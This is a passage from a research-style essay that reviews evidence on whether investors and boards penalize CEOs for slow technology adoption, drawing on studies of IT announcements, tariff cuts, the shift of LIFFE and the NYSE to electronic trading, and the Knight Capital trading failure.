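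An executive in 1999 would have concluded that looking modern raised a company's share price immediately. The study shows that share prices in a boom can be a very poor guide to whether a company has adopted a technology, so a board that judged its CEO by them could have rewarded a change of name. It does not show that companies that kept their old names lost anything.

Investors may also have paid more for large, established companies whose CEOs talked about technology. *Impact of CEO's Digital Technology Orientation and Board Characteristics on Firm Value* (Filatotchev, Lanzolla and Syrigos, 2023) studied 156 S&P 500 companies from 2003 to 2019. It used software to score how closely each CEO's annual shareholder letter resembled a popular handbook, *The Digital Transformation Playbook*, and compared the score with the industry average.

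The researchers calculate that, among CEOs who scored above their industry's average, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) went with a 4% higher Tobin's q the following year. Their published coefficient and standard deviation imply an immediate increase closer to 2%. The scores had almost no correlation with spending on research or equipment, so investors seem to have valued what CEOs said they would do more than what their companies had already bought.

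Investors were somewhat discerning. The premium was 5% where many directors had a background in digital technology, but 0.8% where few did. Filatotchev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that investors care whether the board can help carry out the plan. The premium also shrank to 0.8% where independent directors without digital expertise were powerful, perhaps because investors expected them to obstruct the plan.

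CEOs who scored below their industry's average provide a rare test of whether investors place a lower value on companies with less enthusiastic CEOs. The estimated loss in value was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, a typical shortfall in the score would have initially lowered Tobin's q by less than 2%.

These results don't prove that the letters moved share prices, because CEOs of thriving companies may write more confidently about technology. Filatotchev and colleagues controlled for the previous year's valuation and for fixed differences between companies. They calculated that a factor they left out would need a correlation of more than 0.08 with both the letters and Tobin's q to overturn the main result. They considered such a factor very unlikely, but 0.08 is a weak correlation.

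### Analysts and the older technology

Most of the IT in these studies helped companies run their existing businesses. Other technologies threaten to replace what a company sells, as digital cameras did with film. For those technologies, the evidence points the other way, and incumbents get little encouragement from financial markets to adopt them.

In *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010), management scholar Mary Benner examined how securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, wrote about established companies facing digital photography and internet telephony. She found that analysts paid more attention to the companies' extensions of the old technology than to their moves into the new one. In *Offsetting Illegitimacy?* (2012), Benner and Ram Ranganathan found that analysts' reactions shaped what established companies did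 about the new technology.

This seriously challenges the idea that investors push companies to adopt new technology. An incumbent has to pay for a new technology immediately, which lowers the profits that analysts forecast. If analysts overlook the strategy behind the spending, the CEO gets the blame for the cost and little credit for the move. A CEO who improves the old product is judged more favorably, at least until customers leave. Financial markets may therefore have helped cause the slow adoption that incumbents later became notorious for.

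Benner's findings cover two industries and come from analysts' reports rather than share prices. They also show inattention, which is milder than punishment. But they can be reconciled with the reward for transformative IT projects, because a retailer that reorganizes around its computers can expect higher profits from its existing customers, whereas a film manufacturer that helps digital cameras succeed speeds up the decline of its most profitable product.

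### Commercial reasons to wait

Analysts who favored the older technology may sometimes have been right about profits. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asked why established hard disk drive makers moved to a new generation of product more slowly than new entrants. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. By about 2000, companies that had made only the larger drives had disappeared.

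Bureaucracy and inertia are an obvious explanation, but there is also a commercial one. A new product takes sales from a company's existing product, which economists call cannibalization. Suppose a new drive would earn any company $10 million a year, and waiting a year would cut the cost of launching it by $5 million. An entrant launches now, because waiting would give up $10 million to save $5 million. An incumbent would lose $6 million a year in profits on its old drives, so it does better by waiting, which gives up only $4 million to save $5 million.

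Two other forces could push an incumbent to launch sooner. It may want to keep competitors out, and its experience may make the launch cheaper. Igami built a model containing all these forces and fitted it to industry data from 1981 to 1998. Igami used sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and launch dates to estimate what launching the new drive cost companies. Igami then simulated how the industry would have developed if companies had ignored each force in turn.

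Igami found that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage and a strong motive to keep competitors out, both of which should have made them faster. Cannibalization held them back, and it explains at least 51% of the gap in timing between incumbents and entrants. Inertia would probably have appeared in the model as a higher launch cost for incumbents, but their cost was lower. The result depends on the assumption that companies forecast their industry's future rationally, and it covers a single industry.

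If Igami is right, a new CEO would often have been no faster, because the company would still have had the same old product to protect. In that case, investors had reason to mark the shares down when they learned that a better product was coming, but not for the delay itself. The fall might easily have looked like a response to the CEO's performance.

### Did share prices punish delay?

None of these studies measured how share prices reacted to news that a company was adopting computers or the internet later than expected, so they don't directly test whether investors punish delay. The closest evidence comes from the 72 lagging IT announcements and the CEOs whose letters showed less interest in digital technology than their competitors' did, and neither group showed a measurable loss.

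The strongest direct evidence of a penalty for delay is still the fall in market value at companies that announced a product would launch late. But investors may be punishing the broken promise more than the slowness, and a company that adopts new computers slowly has usually not promised a date. If so, a CEO who plans to adopt a technology cautiously would do better to set a late date and keep it than to announce an early one and miss it.

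Delay probably also cost shareholders money when competitors, such as Dell and Wal-Mart, earned far more from the technology than they spent on it. Much of that loss would have reached the share price gradually, as investors learned of the competitors' success, so an event study covering a few days would have missed it.

The evidence in this section does not clearly show that share prices fell when companies announced they were adopting a technology. Routine projects left share prices roughly unchanged, and the evidence on incumbents threatened by a new technology comes from analysts' reports. Shares do fall when a new system fails badly, but investors are then penalizing the failure rather than the adoption.

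Investors generally seem to have rewarded companies that led in adopting technology more than they punished those that lagged. That could still hurt a slow CEO, because boards compare companies with their competitors. But outside the dot-com boom the premiums for leading were only a few percent, far less than the 17% shortfall that Jenter and Lewellen found among CEOs who left when an activist arrived. A gap that small would rarely have been enough to get a CEO fired.

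## Import competition and offshoring, 1990s and 2000s

Tariffs protecting many US manufacturers fell in the 1990s, and competition from Chinese imports grew. Such changes can make a CEO's experience less useful within a few years, as a new technology can. Unlike the studies of computers and the internet, research on these trade changes has matched them with the departures of individual CEOs. However, it did not measure how quickly each CEO responded, so the results apply to slow adoption only by analogy.

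### When the industry changes

In *Adapt or Perish*, Guay, Taylor and Xiao (2014) asked why boards dismiss CEOs who were once successful. They suspected that some industries change in ways their CEOs cannot adapt to, and tested this on 13,878 observations, each covering one large US company in one year between 1992 and 2008. They excluded financial companies, utilities and CEOs with less than three years in the job.

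Guay and colleagues tracked sales, capital spending, research and development (R&D) and five other measures in 48 industries. They defined a shock as the percentage change in a measure from one year to the next, ignoring its direction. A 20% rise in an industry's sales and a 20% fall both count as a shock of 0.2, because either could call for different skills in a CEO. They then ran a turnover regression for forced departures, with the industry shock in place of slow adoption. The controls included the company's profitability, its share returns in the current and previous year, and the CEO's age. On average, 10% of CEOs were forced out within two years.

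The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of a 100% change in each measure. The second column compares each industry only with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences between industries. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Industry measure | All industries together | Same industry over time |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 1* | 1* |
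| Market value relative to assets | 3* | 2 |
| Capital spending | 1* | 1* |
| R&D spending | 0.1* | 0 |
| Sales | 2* | 1* |
| Concentration (a measure of competition) | 2* | 1 |
| Share of sales made in the US (globalization) | 1* | 1* |
| Advertising | 0 | 0 |

R&D is the closest of the eight to a measure of technological change. If an industry doubled its R&D spending, the chance of a forced departure would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, and this effect disappears in the second column. This is evidence against the idea that boards replace CEOs when technology changes, but R&D reflects inventing products more than adopting other companies' inventions. A retailer that installs computers usually records them as capital spending, which has a larger effect. But capital spending also includes shops and warehouses, so that result may have little to do with technology.

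The other effects are modest too. Guay and colleagues compared the tenth of observations with the smallest shocks to the tenth with the largest. The rate of forced departures differed by 1.4 percentage points for assets, 1.7 for sales and 2.0 for globalization. In a typical year, industry sales changed by about 10%, which by the published coefficient would raise forced departures by at most 0.2 percentage points.

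Guay and colleagues broaden the usual definition of dismissal to include any departure that followed a year in which the company's shares trailed its industry by more than 26%, whatever reason the company gave. This catches some disguised firings, but it also makes part of the link between poor returns and dismissal true by definition.

Most importantly, the regression contains no measure of what the CEO did. A board might have fired one CEO for ignoring a change in the industry and another for overreacting to it, and both would count as CEOs who failed to adapt. In one of the paper's examples, Compaq, then the world's largest maker of personal computers, ousted Eckhard Pfeiffer in 1999, and its chairman said changes in the business required new leadership. Dell was selling computers directly to customers over the internet at the time. Pfeiffer may have lost his job because he was slow to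 adopt this new way of selling, but Compaq was also struggling to stay profitable as prices fell.

### Who was protected

Guay and colleagues found that CEOs' jobs were more exposed to several kinds of shock where the 18 largest public pension funds held more of the shares. They call these funds "activists", though the funds are very different from the hedge funds that usually go by that name. The pension funds held about 3% of the average company. Guay and colleagues estimate that raising this stake from 2% to 4% would add about 2 percentage points to the rate of forced departures after industry sales doubled, but only 0.2 points after a more typical change of 10%.

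CEOs with long tenure were less exposed to shocks to assets, R&D and globalization. Those who also chaired the board were less exposed to shocks to investment and competition, but more exposed when the industry's market value changed sharply relative to its assets. Guay and colleagues interpret most of this as entrenchment, but acknowledge that long-serving CEOs may have lasted because they adapt well.

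Guay and colleagues also argue that keeping the wrong CEO is costly. Among companies that kept their CEOs, the fifth whose CEOs the model had rated most likely to leave later had an annual return on assets about 0.9 percentage points lower than the fifth rated least likely. But the model based its ratings on industry shocks alone, so every CEO in the same industry and year received the same rating. The lower returns could easily have come from the shocks rather than from the CEOs who stayed.

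### Dismissal without failure

A board may replace a CEO who has done nothing wrong. Eisfeldt and Kuhnen (2013), in *CEO turnover in a competitive assignment framework*, model how companies and CEOs look for the best match and how a change in the industry can end a good match. Their earlier summary of the model (Kuhnen and Eisfeldt, 2010) describes each CEO as a combination of skills, such as knowledge of the company, the ability to increase sales and the ability to cut costs. Companies need these skills in different proportions, and competition between companies determines each CEO's pay.

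An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose a CEO scores 8 for growth and 3 for cost-cutting, while an outside candidate scores 3 and 8. The CEO's knowledge of the company is worth 1 extra point. In good times, growth counts for 70% of the job and cost-cutting for 30%:

current CEO: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 1 = 7.5

outside candidate: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5

Cheap imports then arrive, and the weights reverse:

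current CEO: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 + 1 = 5.5

outside candidate: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

The board should now replace the CEO if the loss from switching is less than 1 point. The CEO's ability has not changed, and no amount of extra pay would provide the missing skill.

This offers a possible explanation for Jenter and Kanaan's finding that boards fire more CEOs when the whole industry does badly. Boards may be looking for someone better suited to a slump, rather than blaming the CEO for it. Kuhnen and Eisfeldt tested the model against CEO departures from 1992 to 2006, covering 2,779 listed companies according to Kellogg Insight's *Hiring and Firing at the Top* (2011). As the model predicts, companies that fired their CEO were more likely to hire from outside the industry than companies whose CEO quit or retired. They also found that the new CEOs in these cases earned significantly more than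 the old ones.

These patterns could also appear if boards were punishing CEOs for poor results. A board that blames its CEO may want to hire an outsider, and may have to pay more to attract one to a troubled company.

If the matching model is right, a CEO who adopts a new technology promptly could still lose the job because someone else understands it better. A cautious CEO could be replaced if the board decides that speed has become more valuable than care. But a board that expects accidents or strict regulation should place more value on a CEO who manages risk well.

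### Tariff cuts

Tariff cuts are a better test than changes in industry averages because an individual company has little control over tariffs. Dasgupta, Li and Wang (2017), in *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and Forced CEO Turnover*, studied US manufacturing from 1993 to 2005. They looked for years when an industry's tariff fell by more than three times its usual annual cut, and excluded cuts that the government soon reversed. Of the 93 industries in their sample, 61 had at least one such cut, and these cuts averaged about 1.5 percentage points. They also excluded exporters, which might gain from the same trade agreements.

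The researchers compared forced CEO departures in the three years before each cut with those in the three years after, and then compared this change with the change over the same years in industries without a cut. The annual rate of forced departures rose by 2.0 percentage points, from a base of 4.6%. When the researchers controlled for board size and independence, which reduced the sample by about 30%, the increase was 1.2 points. The effect faded after three years.

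Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether the tariff cuts had targeted industries already in decline, where more CEOs would have lost their jobs anyway. They found no sign that weak sales or earnings predicted the cuts, and their results held in periods when most cuts came from broad international agreements.

These extra departures resemble the direct channel because the regression controls for performance, but boards may have been reacting to lower profits. The regression measures each company's performance relative to its industry, so it doesn't account for the fall in return on equity across the affected industries after the cuts. Boards also became about 27% more sensitive to relative performance, so a CEO who trailed competitors was more likely to lose their job than before.

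UCCS's *How increased competition from tariffs affects CEO turnover within domestic firms* reports that a study of 910 companies from 1992 to 2012, by finance professor Jin Peng and colleagues, also found more CEO changes after tariff cuts. *Firm Competition and CEO Turnover* reports that CEO turnover rose after the US deregulated freight railroads in 1980. Dasgupta and colleagues, however, found no increase in firings after major industry shocks in general. This conflicts with Guay and colleagues' results and suggests that the kind of shock matters. A change in an industry's R&D budget usually doesn't threaten a company's survival the way cheap imports do.

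### Weak boards and new CEOs

After tariff cuts, the rate of CEO firings rose by about 3 percentage points at poorly governed companies, such as those with few independent directors or strong takeover defenses. These companies accounted for almost all of the overall increase. Well-governed companies instead tied their CEO's pay more closely to performance. Dasgupta and colleagues think these companies had already removed their inefficient CEOs, while weak boards tolerated theirs until the company was in danger.

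This seems to contradict the evidence that entrenchment protects CEOs after a shock, but another result helps reconcile the two. Among poorly governed companies, the increase was significant only where shareholders could vote on every director each year. Where directors served staggered terms, with only some up for election each year, CEOs remained fairly safe. Weak governance may therefore allow unsuitable CEOs to accumulate, while the threat of a vote determines whether boards eventually remove them.

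The choice of new CEOs suggests that boards wanted a change of policy. After tariff cuts, companies that hired from outside tended to choose CEOs from businesses that had lower costs and sold more assets. *CEO-Firm Matches* also found that companies were more likely to keep or appoint CEOs with skills suited to intense competition after a tariff cut, and CEOs with skills suited to long-term growth after a tariff increase. The equivalent for technology would be a board replacing a CEO who was slow to adopt it with someone who had adopted it quickly elsewhere.

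Performance also improved after the firings. Dasgupta and colleagues compared companies that fired their CEO with companies of similar size in the same industry that were about as likely to fire theirs but did not. Over two and three years, the companies that fired their CEO improved more in profit margin, return on equity, sales growth and productivity, though not in Tobin's q. This makes it less likely that boards were just looking for scapegoats. But a board willing to fire its CEO may also be willing to make other difficult changes, so the new CEO may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

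In an earlier version of the study, Dasgupta, Li and Wang (2014) report that CEOs forced out after a tariff cut were less likely to find another executive or board position, while CEOs who left voluntarily were not. If companies had dismissed these CEOs only because the job's requirements had changed, other companies that needed their skills should have been more willing to hire them. Either employers took the dismissal as a sign of low ability, or many of these CEOs had performed poorly.

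### CEOs who were reluctant to lay people off

The nearest parallel to cautious deployment in this period is reluctance to lay off employees, which also gives up profit to avoid hurting people. *When do nice guys finish last?* (Keum and Bhatia, 2026) studied "prosocial" CEOs, those more concerned for their employees. When Chinese import competition pressured companies to cut jobs, these CEOs more often left voluntarily and were more often forced out. Their successors came from outside the company and were less prosocial, judging by signs such as less employee-friendly language and less volunteering for charities.

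An earlier summary by Keum (2025) adds that the successors' professional backgrounds did not change, which suggests that boards wanted different attitudes rather than different skills. In *The Wartime CEO*, Keum and Bhatia explain that some prosocial CEOs resign to avoid presiding over mass layoffs. Similarly, if cautious CEOs find it distressing to deploy a system they consider unsafe, some may resign before anyone asks them to. Less cautious people would then take their place, and a count of firings would not include these departures.

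But Keum and Bhatia infer a CEO's reluctance to make layoffs from the CEO's character, and do not compare CEOs who refused to make layoffs with CEOs who agreed. The penalty for restraint also may not be permanent, since boards' attitudes toward cautious CEOs could change. *From a Shareholder to Stakeholder Orientation* examined dismissals at poorly performing large US companies between 1980 and 2015. Before the 2000s, CEOs were more likely to lose their jobs if they had pursued corporate social responsibility, and less likely if they had downsized. This pattern reversed in the early 2000s.

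### Offshoring

Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to the company's own operations or to a contractor. Outsourcing means paying another company to do the work, at home or abroad. The two often overlap, but many of the large outsourcing contracts of the 1990s went to domestic suppliers, so evidence about one applies only partly to the other.

Investors do not seem to have reacted strongly to outsourcing. In *Information Systems Outsourcing Announcements* (2000), David Hayes, James Hunton and Jacqueline Reck studied announcements from the 1990s and found no significant abnormal return, on average, for the companies outsourcing the work. Smaller companies and service companies did better. As with the research on computer projects, the study leaves out companies that announced nothing, including any that kept their work in-house when investors had expected them to outsource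 it.

Average CEO pay rose by 46% in 2003 at the 50 companies outsourcing the most service jobs, compared with 9% at large companies generally, according to *Executive Excess 2004*. The report was published by the Institute for Policy Studies and United for a Fair Economy, two campaigning organizations critical of high executive pay. This is weak evidence that outsourcing caused the raises, because a few very large awards can dominate an average across 50 companies, and CEO pay often rises because the share price has recovered.

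Import competition may also have caused executives to lose more pay if delaying offshoring reduced profits. In *Globalization and the Provision of Incentives Inside the Firm* (2009), Vicente Cuñat and Maria Guadalupe found that greater import competition was associated with a closer link between executives' pay and performance. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar change after tariff cuts, but no significant effect on CEOs' total pay.

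None of these studies shows a board or investors punishing a CEO for declining to offshore. Even the globalization result from Guay and colleagues concerns where an industry sells its products rather than where it makes them. CEOs who refused to offshore may well have lost their jobs when cheaper competitors took their customers, but these studies do not isolate that indirect channel.

Offshoring would be an imperfect guide to risky technology even if the evidence were better. A company can estimate the savings from offshoring fairly well by comparing wages and shipping costs. If the move goes badly, the company can often bring the work back, though at some expense. Most of the harm falls on workers who lose their jobs, and it is visible almost immediately. The main harm from a dangerous technology may be a rare accident that affects people outside the company and is hard to reverse.

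Suppose that offshoring would save a company $10 million a year. A new technology would also bring in $10 million a year, but with a 2% annual chance of an accident that costs the company $200 million and everyone else $400 million. On average, accidents would cost the company $4 million a year and others $8 million. Shareholders would still gain an average of $6 million a year, even though the technology does more harm than good overall. A CEO who adopts it has about a 90% chance of going five years without an accident, and in each of those years would report higher profits than a CEO who held back.

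## Electronic and algorithmic trading, 1997 to 2013

The effects of slow adoption are easier to see at exchanges than at most companies, because the date an exchange starts using computers to match buyers with sellers is public and its competitors' gains show up in monthly market shares. Two of the largest exchanges, in London and New York, kept human traders on a floor for years after others had moved to screens. Both changed leaders within a few years of changing their systems, but it isn't clear that either leader left because the exchange had been slow.

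### How LIFFE lost the Bund

The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened in 1982. Its main products were futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Traders stood in a pit and shouted prices to each other, a method called open outcry. By the mid-1990s, LIFFE's busiest contract was the future on the ten-year German government bond, the Bund. A German exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), offered a competing Bund contract that people traded on screens in their offices.

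For years DTB's share of Bund trading stayed at about 30%. Daniel Hodson, LIFFE's chief executive at the time, later wrote in *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (1999) that DTB's screens had been confined to Germany, but from 1997 it placed them in London, New York and Chicago. It gave the terminals away, added a subsidy and cut its fees. The Independent reported that LIFFE's share fell from about 70% in the summer of 1997 to 30% in March 1998 and 19% in April.

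The collapse was sudden because traders want to be where other traders are. In an invented example, each trade costs a fee plus a penalty for trading where fewer people are, equal to £4 times the other exchange's market share. The floor charges a fee of £1.50 and the screen £0.50. If the floor has 70% of the market, it is cheaper:

floor: 1.50 + 4 × 0.3 = £2.70

screen: 0.50 + 4 × 0.7 = £3.30

Now suppose free terminals reduce the floor's share to 60%:

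floor: 1.50 + 4 × 0.4 = £3.10

screen: 0.50 + 4 × 0.6 = £2.90

The screen is now cheaper, and each trader who leaves the floor gives the others another reason to follow.

LIFFE's directors had little warning from their results. The exchange made a profit of £57 million in 1997, according to *Liffe story* (2024), a history by FIA, a futures industry association. Breedon and Holland (1998), two Bank of England economists, found in *Electronic versus open outcry markets* that the two exchanges had similar variable trading costs and contributed about equally to setting the price. A director who read that study in January 1998 could reasonably have concluded that the floor was still competitive.

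The board had already considered the question in July 1997, when it met to settle its technology strategy. Hodson recalls that the elected directors split 10–10 between floor and electronic trading. Two outside directors and Hodson then voted for electronic trading, which won 13–10. Because the board was so divided, the decision had little effect. In early 1998 LIFFE still planned to run an electronic system alongside the floor, and did not expect to have it ready until the end of 1999. On June 9, 1998, after LIFFE had lost most of the Bund trade, 98% of the members voted to adopt electronic trading as soon as possible.

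Hodson doubts that a firmer vote in 1997 would have saved the Bund contract. With full support, a new system might have been ready for testing in the second quarter of 1998, by which time LIFFE's share had already fallen to 19%. Hodson, who was chief executive during the loss, has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it. If LIFFE lost the Bund because of delay, most of the damage came from decisions made before 1997.

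DTB had advantages besides its technology. In a second lecture, *Formal City Markets and the Global Challenge*, Hodson (1999) credits the loyalty of Frankfurt banks, which kept trading on DTB while its share was low. LIFFE's floor lost trade where a determined rival competed for its business, but it did well elsewhere. Trade in LIFFE's short-term interest-rate futures, which was still on the floor, rose by 58% in the first four months of 1998, according to The Independent's *Liffe faces loss of trade*.

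### Who left, and who was voted out

Hodson resigned in July 1998, and The Independent later reported that Hugh Freedberg had been appointed to replace him. It is unclear whether the board pushed Hodson out. If it did, it removed someone who had voted for the new technology a year earlier, when ten directors voted against it. This looks more like the indirect channel, in which a CEO loses the job because of bad results, than a punishment for resisting change.

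LIFFE also replaced its chairman, Jack Wigglesworth, with Brian Williamson, one of its founders, who took charge in August 1998. *The bright side of Liffe* (Garfield, 1999) describes how Williamson sped up work on the electronic system, announced in November that 60% of the 1,000 staff would go, and closed more than a third of the 20 trading pits by the following April. The last pit closed in November 2000.

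LIFFE's members voted for electronic trading two months before Williamson took over, so the exchange is weaker evidence than it seems that successors speed up adoption. He carried out a decision that losing trading in Bund futures had already forced. LIFFE had also partly recovered before it completed the move to screens, capturing nearly 90% of trading in the main future on euro interest rates by April 1999.

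Mondo Visione's *LIFFE Announces Preliminary Results for 1998* (1999) reports a pre-tax loss of £64 million for the year. LIFFE would have made a profit of £17 million without the £81 million it set aside for moving from floor to screen trading. A board that judged its CEO on that year's profit would have penalized him more for adopting electronic trading than for delaying it.

Members of the Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT) voted out a leader who wanted to move faster on electronic trading. The chairman, Patrick Arbor, supported an electronic alliance with Eurex, the exchange that DTB had become after a merger. In late 1998 he lost an election by 608 votes to 589, according to Euromoney's *Chicago Exchanges*. The winner, David Brennan, was a soybean trader who had campaigned partly against the alliance. The following January the members rejected the alliance by 450 votes to 390, according to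 Mondo Visione's *CBOT Members Vote Against CBOT-EUREX Alliance* (1999).

Technology was one of several issues in the election. The Bond Buyer's *CBOT Elects David Brennan Chairman; First Challenge Is NASD* reports that Brennan objected to the cost of the alliance, and that some members disliked Arbor's suggestion of an eventual merger with Chicago's other large exchange. The margin was 19 votes, so any of these issues could have decided the result.

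The resistance was also brief. Eurex overtook CBOT in trading volume in early 1999, and Brennan changed his position that spring after a power struggle among the exchange's leaders (CNN Money, *CBOT links with Eurex*, 1999). In June the members voted 750 to 126 for the alliance, which Arbor had supported before losing his post about six months earlier.

### Why member-owned exchanges could resist

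At LIFFE and CBOT, traders also owned the exchange. Pirrong, in *Electronic Exchanges Are Inevitable and Beneficial*, explains why this suited floor trading. A floor trader's skills, such as reading the mood of a pit, and reputation among other traders were worth little anywhere else, so an outside owner could have raised fees until most of the traders' profit was gone. Owning the exchange protected traders from this.

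The same arrangement gave them a veto over technology that would make those skills worthless. Suppose an exchange has 60 floor traders and 40 banks as members, each with one vote. Moving to screens would cost each floor trader £50,000 a year and save each bank £200,000. The members as a group would gain £5 million a year:

40 × £200,000 − 60 × £50,000 = £5 million

But the proposal would lose by 60 votes to 40. An outside owner who could charge the banks for part of their savings would go ahead with it.

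*Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) models this problem. In the model, a cooperative with a cost advantage tends to use it to shield its members from competition, and the member who casts the deciding vote may not want what members want on average. Outside ownership is also flawed, because owners tailor their decisions to the customers most likely to leave instead of the average customer. An earlier paper, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), concludes that cooperatives become relatively less efficient as competition increases and as a few members come to have much more at stake than the rest, both of which happened in the 1990s.

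Member ownership also shut out most of the people who can punish a slow CEO. An activist or hostile bidder could not buy shares on the open market and demand faster adoption. A member-owned exchange also could not sell shares to the public to pay for a new system. According to Pirrong, the Chicago Board Options Exchange tried to raise money for technology by selling new memberships, but its existing members refused to allow it. Competitors were therefore the main source of pressure, and they took years to become a serious threat.

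However, ownership by users does not always slow adoption. German banks owned 81% of the German stock and futures markets, by Pirrong's figures, and DTB was electronic from the start. The banks had no trading floor to defend. Adoption depended on whether the owners with the most votes would lose from the technology. LIFFE's members also approved electronic trading before outside investors arrived, so they changed their minds because LIFFE was losing business, not because it had new owners.

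Hodson blames LIFFE's paralysis on its cooperative structure. The June 1998 vote also began LIFFE's conversion into a for-profit company with outside shareholders. In 2002 Williamson oversaw its sale to the European exchange group Euronext for £555 million.

### The New York Stock Exchange

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was also owned by its members and kept its trading floor. A firm called a specialist managed the trading in each stock, quoting prices and buying or selling with its own money when other traders would not. Richard Grasso, who became chairman in 1994, strongly supported this system. He resigned in September 2003, and within three years the exchange had a new chief executive, outside shareholders and electronic trading.

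The stated reason for Grasso's resignation was his pay. On August 27, 2003, the exchange announced that it had extended his contract and paid him $139.5 million in benefits accrued over his career. Within a week, William Donaldson, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, wrote to the exchange about the payment. The board then asked Grasso to resign, according to CBS News' *Stock Chief Resigns Under Fire*.

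Michael LaBranche, who ran one of the largest specialist firms, was among those calling for Grasso to go. Specialists had the most to lose from electronic trading, so LaBranche is unlikely to have wanted a successor who would adopt it faster. Grasso's results were not poor either, as more than 400 companies had moved their listings to the exchange from Nasdaq, its main electronic competitor, under Grasso.

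Other accounts give technology a larger role in Grasso's departure. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* says that by the time he left, he could no longer hold back electronic trading. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the pay dispute drew attention to other complaints, including doubts about whether the specialist system was fair to investors. Grasso may have lost allies over these complaints, but the disclosure of a $139.5 million payment is enough to explain why the head of a not-for-profit exchange had to leave.

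The new chief executive, John Thain, arranged a merger with Archipelago, an electronic trading company. The deal closed in 2006 and ended member ownership. In October of that year the NYSE began offering fully automated access to its displayed prices. This fits the pattern of a successor who speeds up adoption, but a change in the law was also pushing the exchange toward automation.

Under the old rules, other markets could not trade at a price worse than the one displayed on the NYSE floor, even though a person there had to respond to each order. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended this protection for prices that required a manual response. Electronic markets could then ignore those prices, so any NYSE chief executive would have had to automate or lose most of the business. Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president in the mid-2000s, later said that its officials had known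 even before the pay dispute that specialists could not handle the volume needed to compete.

Figures in the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) show how quickly the business then moved:

| | January 2005 | October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to complete a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

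The NYSE lost most of its market share while it was speeding up its trading. It had lost little by being slow as long as the rules protected manual prices, and automation did not restore its former position. However, the merger with Archipelago made up for part of the loss. In September 2009, the electronic market gained in the merger handled 13.2% of all US share trading, almost as much as the NYSE itself, which handled 14.7%.

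Neither case is a clear example of the direct channel, because Hodson had backed the new technology and Grasso left over pay. The threat to exchanges that were slow to adopt technology came from customers in London and from a regulator in New York. In both cities it emerged late and then developed quickly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Once trading was electronic, a software error could do damage faster than people could stop it. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

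The NYSE was starting a new program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had updated its software so that its customers could take part. The schedule was tight, because the SEC had approved the program only on July 3. The error developed in four steps:

1. Knight's order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, still contained code that the company had stopped using in 2003. This code split a large order into small ones, and a counter told it to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares.
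2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. It did not test whether the old code still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the NYSE program and reused the signal that had once switched on the old code. It meant to delete the old code at the same time.
4. From July 27 a technician installed the new code on the router's servers, but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work.

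When the market opened, the eighth server received the signal and started the old code. Without its counter, the code kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old code on those too. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it used test data in live trading by mistake. It had fixed that fault without looking for similar ones.

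Within a week a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million, in return for securities convertible into most of its shares. Thomas Joyce remained CEO for another 11 months, until Knight merged in July 2013 with GETCO, a trading firm that had joined the rescue. GETCO's Daniel Coleman became CEO of the combined company, and Joyce became executive chairman but left soon afterwards.

Knight's shareholders lost most of their stake in the rescue almost immediately after the failure, while the CEO stayed through the emergency. One case cannot show how boards usually treat such failures, but this one shows that a technology error can threaten a company's survival within an hour. LIFFE, by contrast, had about a year between its first losses and its change of policy.

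### The Market Access Rule

Knight had broken a rule designed for this kind of accident. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange and has three main requirements:

- **Limits before trading.** A broker's systems must block orders that would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, for instance because the price is far off or the order is a duplicate.
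- **Review.** The broker must describe its controls in writing and check at least once a year that they work.
- **Certification by the CEO.** Every year the CEO must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The limits have to act before an order reaches the market, and Knight's did not. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a screen that showed trades only after they had happened, displayed no limits and raised no alarm.

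Certification made little difference either. In March 2012 Joyce signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than saying that its controls complied. The SEC found that the wording was a drafting error that Joyce had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report that contained a similar error. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, instead of asking what would happen if the router failed.

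The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The SEC brought the case against the company, not Joyce. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the accident, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

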